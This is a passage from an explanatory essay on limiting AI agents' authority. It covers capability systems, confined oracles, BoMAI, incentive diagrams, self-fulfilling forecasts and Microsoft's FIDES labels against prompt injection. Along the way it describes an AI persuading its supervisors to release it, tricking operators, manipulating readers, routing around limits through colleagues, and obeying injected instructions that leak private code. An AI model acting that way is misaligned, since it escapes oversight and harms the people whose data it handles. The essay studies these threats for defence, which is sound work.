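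This doesn't help if the user's own task requires the payroll. The agent then holds the reference, and the email's sender can try to persuade the agent to misuse it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model stops people from writing bad programs, and that a deputy has to remember what each reference is for. The compiler does this in a few lines of fixed code, but a language model has to work out what each reference is for from a prompt that mixes the user's words with the sender's.

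### Why a list of permissions is too short

Suppose Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't, but Alice sends Bob a copy whenever he asks. Bob can then find out what is in the file, which Miller and Shapiro describe as authority without permission. His authority depends partly on the permissions in the system and partly on how Alice behaves.

Authority to alter things can spread in the same way. Here is an invented office with two programs:

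| Program | May read | May alter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Style guide | To-do list |
| Publisher | To-do list | Company website |

The agent's row in the table doesn't mention the website. If the publisher carries out any instruction it finds on the to-do list, the agent can put anything on the website. If the publisher only corrects spelling on pages named in the list, the agent can cause only spelling corrections. The table is the same in both cases because only the publisher's code differs.

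A cautious reviewer can still get something from the table. Write $x \rightarrow y$ if $x$ may alter $y$ or $y$ may read $x$. The agent can affect the website only if a chain of arrows leads there, and in this office one does:

$$\text{agent} \rightarrow \text{to-do list} \rightarrow \text{publisher} \rightarrow \text{website}.$$

Because there is a chain, the answer is "maybe", and the reviewer has to read the publisher's code to learn more. Without a chain, the answer would be a reliable "no", at least for channels that the system's rules recognise. The same question applies to an entry on a list of approved network addresses, since the agent can use whatever the service at that address will do on request.

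Permission lists can mislead even when everyone is careful. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everybody with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro imagine that Alice follows good practice by lending Bob access to Carol through a small go-between program, so that she can withdraw it later. The officer's list for Carol will then include the go-between but not Bob, even though he has access.

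### A read-only mailbox

The simplest way to give an agent less access to an object is to give it a read-only reference. The system can build the limit into the reference, or a programmer can put a small program in front of the object to pass on read requests and drop write requests. Either method works for a single page of text, but can fail for an object that contains references to other objects, as most useful objects do.

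KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys. It stores data in pages of 4,096 bytes and keys in nodes with 16 slots each. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes three kinds of key to a node. A node key lets its holder take keys out of the slots and put keys in. A fetch key only lets the holder take them out. A sense key does the same but weakens every key taken out, so a node key comes out as a sense key and a page key comes out as a read-only one.

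Suppose a mailbox consists of such nodes and pages. Slot 1 of the top node leads to the inbox, and slot 5 of the inbox leads to a message from the owner's bank. The owner wants an agent to summarise the mail without changing any of it, and gives the agent one key to the top node.

| What the agent tries | With a fetch key | With a sense key |
|---|---|---|
| Change the top node | Fails | Fails |
| Take the key from slot 1 | Gets a node key to the inbox | Gets a sense key to the inbox |
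| Take the key from slot 5 of the inbox | Gets a read-write key to the message | Gets a read-only key to the message |
| Read the message | Works | Works |
| Rewrite the message | Works | Fails |
| Empty slot 5, so the message vanishes from the inbox | Works | Fails |

The fetch key is read-only for the one node it leads to. But the agent can get a full key to the inbox in one step, where the owner's restriction has no effect. Hardy writes that, as far as KeyKOS's designers knew, earlier capability systems had no read-only key to a whole structure of this kind.

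The sense key prevents changes however deep the folders go. Let $s(k)$ be the weakened version of key $k$. The agent starts with $s(k_0)$, where $k_0$ is the owner's key to the top node. Whenever it uses a weakened key to take out a key $k$, it receives $s(k)$. Every key it gets from the mailbox therefore has the form $s(k)$, and no key of that form permits a change. This holds for any number of steps and any choice of slots, so a cleverer agent can't get around it. The argument assumes that the agent has no other key to the mailbox.

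EROS, which Heiser (2002) describes as a redesign of KeyKOS, kept this idea under the name "weak" capabilities. Anything a program fetches through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak itself. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) explains that this is because a read-only object may contain a read-write capability.

This protection can also block harmless programs. Suppose slot 2 of the mailbox leads to a search program. A sense key delivers an empty key in its place, because calling a program might change something and the kernel can't determine whether it will. The agent must then read the messages one by one, or the owner must supply a search program and trust it to change nothing. Shapiro points out that the EROS kernel has the same limitation for any object that users build themselves.

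A sense key also does not protect confidentiality. The agent can read every message in the mailbox, and its other references determine whether it can leak their contents.

### Taking access back

Capability systems can revoke access, even though nobody else can remove a capability from Bob once he holds it. David Redell described a way to do this in 1974, before some researchers concluded from that restriction that it was impossible. If Alice wants to lend Bob access to Carol, she creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. She gives Bob a capability to the forwarder and keeps the switch. The forwarder passes Bob's messages to Carol until Alice uses the switch. Bob still has his capability after that, but it no longer gives him access to Carol. If he has passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

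Bob keeps whatever he has already read. A simple forwarder may also let a direct reference through. Suppose an agent uses one to request a mailbox's inbox and receives an ordinary reference to it. The agent can still use the inbox after the owner cuts off the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro note that the simple design relies on Carol not handing out direct references to herself. Rajunas and colleagues go further, advising that anyone who must be sure of revoking a connection should generally not let keys pass across it.

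A membrane controls the references that cross it, in either direction, by wrapping each one in a new forwarder and connecting all the forwarders to one switch. In the example, the agent would receive a wrapped inbox, and any message it took from the inbox would be wrapped too. Using the switch once would end the agent's access to the inbox and those messages. A membrane can also provide read-only access to objects that users have built by filtering requests, but its programmer has to know which requests change something.

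Sometimes a membrane cuts off too much access. In *Question about a capability pattern*, a discussion among capability designers, Bob shares some of his access with an outside firm, Zebra Copy. When Bob leaves his company and loses his access, Zebra Copy loses its access too. One participant suggests giving Zebra Copy its own membrane once the legal department has verified that the firm is genuine.

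Matt Rice notes in a later discussion, *Delegation technologies* (2026), that access across a network is harder to withdraw. The order to stop may arrive late or not at all, and a fast agent can do a lot in the meantime.

### Boebert's objection

In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a pure capability system can't enforce Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down. He imagined a perfect official who hands out capabilities strictly by the rules. A Low program gets permission to read and write a Low file. A High program gets permission to read and write a High file, and to read the Low file but not write to it. The attack has four steps:

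1. The Low program takes its own capability to write to the Low file and stores it in the Low file.
2. The High program reads the Low file, as it may, and finds the capability there.
3. The High program reads a secret from the High file.
4. It uses the capability to write the secret into the Low file, where the Low program can read it.

The leak occurs even though the official made no mistakes, because a program that may use a capability may also pass it on. Later papers cited Boebert's argument as proof that capabilities can't confine programs at all.

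Miller and colleagues reply that the second step treats reading data and reading capabilities as one operation, but nearly all capability systems separate them. In KeyKOS, for instance, a page can't contain a key. The official can let the High program read data but not capabilities from the Low level, which stops the attack at step 2. They also cite a formal proof by Shapiro and Weber that any capability system with separate controls on the two kinds of transfer can enforce the rule.

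A defender of Boebert could say that his claim covered only unmodified machines, and that the separate controls are an extra mechanism. Miller and colleagues answer that their system meets his own definition of an unmodified machine. Boebert wrote in 2003 that his paper "remains, no more than an offhand remark".

Whichever side is right about the definition, Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works where a capability is just a string of bits. Such strings are common on the web. They include API keys, which programs send to web services to prove that they have access, and links that let anyone who has them edit a document. Suppose a message in the mailbox contains an editing link. The sense key stops the agent from changing the message, but if the agent can also use the web, it can read the link and edit the document. Keeping passwords and keys out of an agent's sandbox, as Anthropic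 recommends, is therefore worthwhile even when the agent is only allowed to read.

### A one-way channel

Miller and Shapiro answer Boebert with a program. A customer called Cassie wants a low-level program, Q, to send numbers to a high-level program, Bond, and wants nothing to come back. She trusts neither of them. She creates a variable that holds one whole number, and two objects that share it, a writer and a reader. The writer's only operation stores a number in the variable, and the reader's only operation returns that number. Cassie gives the writer to Q and the reader to Bond.

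Bond has no means of storing anything, so he can't reply. Q can't read back the number he has just written. If Q tries Boebert's trick and sends a capability through the writer, the writer rejects it because it accepts only whole numbers. A reviewer who looked only at the connections would have to conclude that a capability might get through, since the writer could in principle pass on anything Q gave it. The reviewer can rule this out by reading a few lines of code.

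Cassie must also be sure that Q and Bond have no other way to communicate. Their code comes from a manufacturer, Max, whom she doesn't trust either. Miller and Shapiro compare her problem to buying a pocket calculator. The buyer can see that no wires come out of it, so she knows it can't send her finances to its maker. Cassie gets the same assurance from a factory, a trusted program that combines Max's code with references that she alone supplies. If Max offered a service that was already running on his own machine, she couldn't tell what else it was connected to. Most users of AI agents have this problem with the model itself. They can restrict the tools that a harness offers, but the model runs on its developer's computers.

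Their argument leaves out covert channels. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge that KeyKOS had some covert timing channels, and say a virtual clock, like the one Lipner had considered, could close them.

### Who chooses the references

Systems like these have long been practical. In *Capabilities in production systems* (2025), the software engineer Kenton Varda says that Binder and Mojo, foundational parts of Android and the Chrome browser, are capability systems, though such systems aren't always pure. But the designs assume that somebody knows which references a program needs. Hardy could easily list them for the compiler, which needed the statistics file and whatever output file the user picked.

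A desktop program can let its user choose which files it may access. In Shapiro's sketch of an EROS desktop, a program separate from the word processor handles opening and saving files. The word processor then needs no access to the user's folders. When the user picks a letter from a list, that selection also gives the word processor access to the letter.

An agent's instructions usually don't specify which items it needs. Answering a supplier's complaint might require two emails and a contract, or a year of invoices, and the user may not know which until somebody has looked. The user can grant access to the whole mailbox and all the contracts, but this brings back much of the risk of ambient authority. The agent can instead request each item when it needs it, but the user may then have to answer dozens of requests. Another program or AI model can also choose the references for each task,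 and researchers have begun to build such layers for agents. If a model reads the complaint before choosing, however, the supplier can influence what the agent receives.

KeyKOS also lacked a good way to review old choices. In 1986 its designers planned a security administrator that would record every connection and when it changed, but they had only a prototype of its database.

### When the recipient helps

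An agent with a well-chosen set of references can still get around its limits if a program or person it can reach will act for it. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* describes a system that handles this problem by keeping the powerful part small. A router running a large, untrusted copy of Linux connects to one of several networks, while a small manager program has access to all of them. When the user switches networks, the manager removes the old router and starts a fresh one for the new network. The kernel's proof shows that the router can't exceed its access, but somebody has to verify separately that the manager doesn't misuse its own.

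It is feasible to verify a small program with one job this way, but not a colleague or another AI model. Suppose an agent may read the mailbox and send Bob messages, and Bob may delete mail. The agent asks Bob to delete the bank's message, and he does. No capability has passed between them, so neither the sense key nor a membrane has anything to block. Restricting the agent to Cassie's one-way channel wouldn't help if Bob were at the other end and had agreed that the number 5 meant "delete message 5".

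Miller and colleagues propose giving Alice no reference to Bob if he is untrustworthy. For the agent, this would mean cutting it off from everyone who might do what it asks, including the owner who reads its summaries.

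## Arguments about confining agents with goals of their own

An agent whose output nobody reads can't persuade anyone to act for it, but it is also useless to its owner. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers examined this dilemma for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He asked whether researchers could study such a system safely if none of its actions had any effect outside a computer simulation.

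### A world with no leaks

Chalmers imagined building AI systems inside a virtual world whose laws gave them no way to act on the real one. Researchers would watch them, perhaps through many generations of improvement, and release only systems that proved benign. He called this ideal "leakproof" and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. As soon as researchers look at the virtual world, information has left it and can affect what they do. They can also connect a system to the internet, and a system that understood people well enough could work out what would make them do it, such as a promise to cure a disease.

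He therefore also wanted to limit what the system could observe. It would receive no messages from people and no texts about them, and the simulation would contain as few hints as possible that somebody had designed it. Today's language models don't meet this condition, even without tools, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

Chalmers thought a superintelligent system that wanted to escape a virtual world would almost certainly succeed, but he still recommended confining earlier, less able systems to virtual worlds. He also suggested running the AI's mind separately from the simulated physics, so that an AI examining its simulated body would find no brain there. This would make it harder for the AI to study or improve itself.

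*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a less isolated design called an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. An oracle has permission to print an answer, but its authority includes everything readers do because of that answer. In the worst-case formula, $A$ is now the set of possible answers, and the harm $h(a)$ depends on how people respond to each one. Even if answers are limited to a single page of text, there are far more possible answers than anyone could check.

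People have informally tested whether a confined AI could persuade its supervisor to release it, with one person playing the AI, or "oracle", and another playing the supervisor. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) reports that the oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. A few games between volunteers don't reveal much about AI systems, but researchers have since measured directly how persuasive those systems are.

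### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward would then give such an answer. They propose one design that changes the reward and another that limits the answers.

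The counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose an investor wants to know what a company's share price will be in three months.

1. The oracle writes down a forecast, $o$.
2. With some small probability, a random device triggers an "erasure", which hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price $F$ and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
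3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the investor read the forecast.

Let $I_E$ be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. With the squared error as the measure of accuracy, the reward is $R = -I_E (F-o)^2$, and its expected value after an erasure is

$$-\text{Var}(F \mid E) - \left(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\right)^2.$$

Nobody reads $o$ after an erasure, so the oracle can't affect the price or its variance. It does best by forecasting the price it expects if nobody sees the forecast, which makes the second term zero. A message that would persuade the investor to release the oracle earns it nothing, because the investor reads the message only after the reward is settled.

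In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast was public, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a public forecast therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the network had no incentive to give it. The network was also too simple to try to escape, so the case for safety rests on the argument about rewards.

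An oracle can give useful warnings by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. If an oracle forecasts that 400 people will drown when a river floods, the town can evacuate. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users don't lose any real answers.

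The design has practical limits. The automatic system has to be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will run the trial after an erasure. Users also can't safely put the same question to a replacement oracle after an erasure, because the original oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the replacement's answer. The oracle must also have no way to manipulate the system that scores it, which makes that system part of the enforcer.

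### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. This shrinks $A$ directly, whereas the counterfactual oracle can still print a dangerous message but gains nothing from it.

Each reward must depend on a single answer, because several safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose engineers are confident that no 5-bit message could do harm, but they need a 10-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities. They ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but the engineers have not checked the 1,024 combinations, and one combination might get both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which is possible only for some questions.

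People read an oracle's answers, so the oracle can influence what it predicts. For example, it may be rewarded for naming the company whose shares will rise most next week, and investors may buy those shares because it named them. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. They warn most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

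A short list of allowed answers also doesn't guarantee small consequences. The oracle can't argue for its release in a single "yes", but that answer can affect millions of people if the question is whether to approve a drug.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads the text BoMAI prints on a screen, types replies, and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this first ends the session, or episode, and sets any remaining rewards to zero.

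BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then that episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power outside would not help it. An ordinary reward-maximising agent, by contrast, might gain a great deal from taking control of whoever hands out its rewards.

This reasoning works only if the agent believes it. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and its experience could fit equally well with the theory that its reward is the number the operator types or the theory that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. An agent that accepted the second theory might try to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting some process that would later change the memory.

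Cohen and colleagues address this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses $\ell$ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take extra cells. If it takes ten extra cells and $\beta = 1/2$, the simpler theory starts with odds of $2^{10}$ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1, other things being equal. Experience that fits both theories equally well won't change those odds. BoMAI plans with whichever theory is most probable.

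Call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything that the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. Let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the most probable theory at the start of episode $i$. The theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\,\exists i_0 \;\; \forall i > i_0 : \;\hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\,\right] = 1.$$

A harsh enough penalty can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired that the agent always plans with a benign theory from some episode onwards. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes but does so less and less often.

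The safety theorem assumes that one of the theories BoMAI considers is true. BoMAI therefore has to be able to represent the whole world, so no real computer could run it. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this last assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that among successful programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

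The theorem also does not give a date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. By contrast, the actions of an email assistant or coding agent reach the outside world throughout the task.

Even a BoMAI with no interest in the outside world could do harm there. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, so a persuasive but faulty drug design earns as much reward as a correct one if the operator can't tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, since people could find the mistake and bring a better-informed team to the next episode. This is reasonable as long as somebody finds the mistake before anyone uses the drug.

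### When an agent gains from observing or controlling something

BoMAI's designers reasoned from a diagram of what can affect what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns such diagrams into a general test. An arrow from one variable to another means the first can directly affect the second. Arrows into the agent's decision show what the agent observes, and the diagram also marks the utility, the quantity the agent maximises.

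| Question about a variable $X$ | Definition | What to look for in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent gain from observing $X$? | It can expect more utility if it sees $X$ before deciding | $X$ carries information about utility the decision can affect, beyond what the agent already observes |
| Would it gain from setting $X$? | It could expect more utility if it also chose how $X$ gets its value | A chain of arrows from $X$ to the utility |
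| Does it have an incentive to control $X$ through its decision? | Under every optimal policy, the decision's effect through $X$ changes the expected utility | A chain of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the utility |

The test for setting $X$ ignores arrows from observations that can't help the agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the diagram fails a test, no system with that diagram has the corresponding incentive. If it passes, some such system has the incentive, though perhaps not the one being examined. Like a chain of permissions between programs, the diagram can reliably rule something out but otherwise shows only that it is possible.

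One of their examples is a program that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect the reader's opinions, and the opinions affect what the reader clicks on:

$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}.$$

The program may therefore have an incentive to change the reader's opinions. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by changing the reward. A separate model predicts how many clicks each post would get given the reader's original opinions, and the program maximises that prediction. The posts can still change the reader's opinions, but those changes do not affect the reward.

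In a hypothetical two-day example with invented numbers, the program shows the reader one post a day. The reader starts out clicking on 40% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones. Seeing an angry post on the first day raises the chance of clicking on another the next day to 70%.

| Plan | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted for the original reader |
|---|---|---|
| Two calm posts | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
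| Two angry posts | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

A program that maximises actual clicks makes the reader angry, while one that maximises predicted clicks shows calm posts. The second program is just as able to make the reader angry as the first. If the reader had originally preferred angry posts, it would show them and might change the reader's opinions as a side effect, which the test for incentives does not count.

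A designer can use permissions to cut the arrow from the agent's decision to $X$, or change the reward to cut the arrow from $X$ to the utility. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI both depend on the second kind of cut. An agent whose output people read would be useless if the first arrow were cut completely, so its designer has to rely at least partly on what the agent maximises.

Restricting what an agent observes can fail in a less obvious way when something the agent still observes depends on what is hidden. In another of the examples, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The program isn't given an applicant's race, but race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, so the predictions respond to race through the school. To prevent this, the university has to hide the school too.

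The method needs a correct diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compare the strength of incentives and works poorly when causal relationships change over time. It also applies only to an agent that maximises the utility in the diagram, and a trained model may have learned to pursue something else.

### Forecasting a bank run

An oracle that only forecasts the future can still change it, because people can act on the forecasts they read. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated it with an invented bank run. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) explains that in a real bank run, a rumour that depositors are about to withdraw too much money can make them do it, and the bank may collapse.

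In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked when a public prediction could still come true. *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents their answer along with a pencil-and-paper proof by Herbert Simon. The proof uses a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. So if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one forecast comes true.

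There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. If it announces the probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The forecast comes true when $f(p) = p$, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper starts slightly below it and keeps revising its forecast to match the new probability, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts slightly above, the forecast rises to 90%. The stable forecasts are therefore 10%, where the bank is fairly safe, and 90%, where it will probably fail.

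Forecasters often earn scores under rules that reward honesty when the forecast has no influence. One such rule gives twice the probability assigned to what happened, minus $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In the bank example it produces these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
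| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The rule gives the two stable honest answers the same score, although one of them ruins the bank. A forecaster scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in the ordinary case, there is a situation with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, some rules can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove this is impossible for three or more outcomes. They also describe training methods that lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, though in the bank example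 the result could still be either 10% or 90%.

A forecaster that is not permitted to act on the world could still have a reason to change it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that such a system might steer towards very stable worlds, because they are the easiest to predict. People might go along with a forecast even if they disliked it. For example, a depositor who reads that a bank run is likely has good reason to withdraw her money, though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

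Many questions don't carry this risk. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is not self-fulfilling, because the sun will rise whatever people expect.

The counterfactual oracle would avoid the choice by forecasting what happens if nobody reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, since the person who asked is going to read it. He keeps the question about what happens after people read the answer, but has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Let $r(C)$ be the chance of a run if readers act on the set $C$. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

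$$C = \{\, r(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

If readers narrow the reported set $C$ to any part of it, $C'$, the resulting probability will still be in $C$. Adding members to $C$ can only add members to the right-hand side, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an equation has a smallest solution, so the oracle has no choice to make.

In one version of the rule, the oracle reports an interval. For simple questions, and under a mild condition, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the stable answer that repeated forecasting would reach. If the chance of a bank run would be 20% without a forecast and the stable answer is 10%, the oracle would report 10% to 20%. This leaves out the self-fulfilling answer of 90%. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but for this bank it would have to cover everything from 10% to 90%, which is too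 wide to help a depositor much. Both versions also need the oracle's estimate of how readers will react, which an oracle with goals of its own could misreport.

### Tools and the pull towards agency

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could avoid many of these dangers by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A much more powerful system could likewise calculate which action best served some purpose, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought people normally developed software this way.

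The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people will tend to turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. A person who has to approve every step slows the system down, so a business that lets its software act will tend to outcompete one that only takes its software's advice. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend their computing time. A system that learns only from what people give it lacks these advantages.

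The history of language models supports the economic part of his argument. A model that only produces text is close to Karnofsky's tool, and companies turned such models into agents by adding a harness. Still, a commercial product can combine the two approaches, as OpenAI's dots do. Chalmers had taken a middle position in 2010. He thought that systems without goals of their own might be a useful first step, but that people would eventually build autonomous ones anyway.

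*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) revives the case for tools by proposing Scientist AI, which would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty. To keep it from becoming an agent, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or asking it only counterfactual questions. They want to use it for scientific research, including research on how to build more intelligent AI safely, and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

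This partly answers Gwern, because a guardrail doesn't have to do an agent's job better than the agent. Companies would still have to accept the delays and blocked actions. The guardrail's estimates would also determine what the agent may do, so their accuracy would matter as much as any permission. According to Heitzig, later work by Bengio and colleagues (2026) has moved from counterfactual questions to asking what will happen once people read the answer. This brings back the problem of multiple self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig offers his rule to replace a step that the programme currently leaves to audited human judgement.

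Research on AI control assumes that developers should plan as though the model may be working against them. Armstrong and O'Rourke were nearly as pessimistic about their oracle, but they assumed that it maximised the reward they gave it, which depended only on answers that nobody read. If training has produced some other goal, the oracle may have a reason to influence the people who read its answers.

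## Experiments that track what an agent has read

Even a model with harmless goals can follow a stranger's instructions if it reads them. Most experiments with information-flow control for AI agents study this case, assuming that the user and the model are honest and that an attacker controls some of the text the agent reads. The main example is Microsoft's FIDES, which labels everything the agent reads and checks the labels before each tool call (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

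### How FIDES runs a task

Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. The labels combine much as Denning's do. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

A task then runs in a loop:

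1. The planning model receives the user's request, which counts as trusted.
2. The model requests a tool call. Whatever it writes gets the combined label of everything in its prompt.
3. The enforcer compares the labels with the policy for that tool, and either runs the call or blocks it.
4. The tool returns its result with a label on each part, such as the sender and the body of an email.
5. If a part has a stricter label than the prompt, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other parts go into the prompt as usual.

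The model can use a variable without seeing its contents. Suppose a user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to Bob on Slack. The agent requests the emails, receives three variable names, and passes them to the tool that sends messages. The harness replaces the names with the text of the emails just before sending. The planning model never sees an instruction hidden in one of the emails, although Bob receives it.

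If the user wants a summary, some model has to read the emails. FIDES uses the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model has the tools but doesn't see untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model's summary goes into another variable, which the planning model can send to Bob. A malicious email can still make the summary empty or misleading, but it can't change who receives the summary.

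Sometimes the planning model must know what a variable contains to choose its next step. It can open the variable, but the untrusted text then enters its prompt and the stricter label applies for the rest of the task. Or it can ask the quarantined model a question and allow only certain answers, such as yes or no. A single yes or no gives an attacker very little influence over the agent, so a policy may let the agent see the answer and still act. Many such answers give an attacker more influence, as with the low-bandwidth oracle. FIDES's label records the type of answer but not how many the agent has received.

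### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the trusted-action rule, the agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if no untrusted data influenced the tool call. A developer can relax this rule for parts of a call. For example, a message's recipient might have to come from a trusted source, while its text may come from a web search.

Under the permitted-reader rule, data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read $x$. The agent may send $x$ to a group $S$ only if $S \subseteq R(x)$. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$.

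Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Here is who may read the agent's reply:

| What the agent has read | Permitted readers of the reply | May it reply to Marco unasked? |
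|---|---|---|
| Marco's email | Alex, Marco | Yes |
| Marco's email and Priya's | Alex | No |
| Both, if Priya had copied in Marco | Alex, Marco | Yes |

In the second row, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} leaves only Alex, so the agent has to ask him before replying. The label depends on what the agent has read, whatever the reply contains, so even "Alex will get back to you next week" would need his approval. An agent that answered Marco before opening Priya's email would not need it.

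The other example does involve an attacker. Alex's coding agent can read his company's private code on GitHub and post comments in its public projects. An outsider opens an issue, a public request for a change, that asks for a comment containing information from the private code. Alex has good reasons for giving the agent both permissions, but together they allow the leak. The issue is labeled public and untrusted, and the code is labeled private. Once the agent has read both, its prompt is untrusted and private, and the policy stops the agent from posting in public. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, is not interrupted.

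In the worst-case formula, $A$ is the set of courses of action open to the agent. A fixed list of permissions sets $A$ before the task starts, whereas labels shrink $A$ as the agent reads. Alex can therefore keep both permissions, as long as the agent doesn't combine them in a dangerous way.

Reading can also send information out, and Microsoft suggests default rules that account for this. A read-only tool that reads only from a closed system can always run. A read-only tool that contacts the outside world can run if everything in the request is public. A tool that can destroy data may always need a person's approval.

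### Tasks that depend on the data

Labels are cheap for some tasks and expensive for others. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data are $d$. Costa and colleagues call the task data-independent if a single sequence works for all possible data:

$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Otherwise the task is data-dependent, and the agent has to learn something about the data before it can choose what to do.

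| Task | What the planning model has to see |
|---|---|
| Send my latest emails to Bob | Nothing in the emails |
| Send Bob a summary of them | Nothing, since the quarantined model can write the summary |
| If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar | One yes or no |
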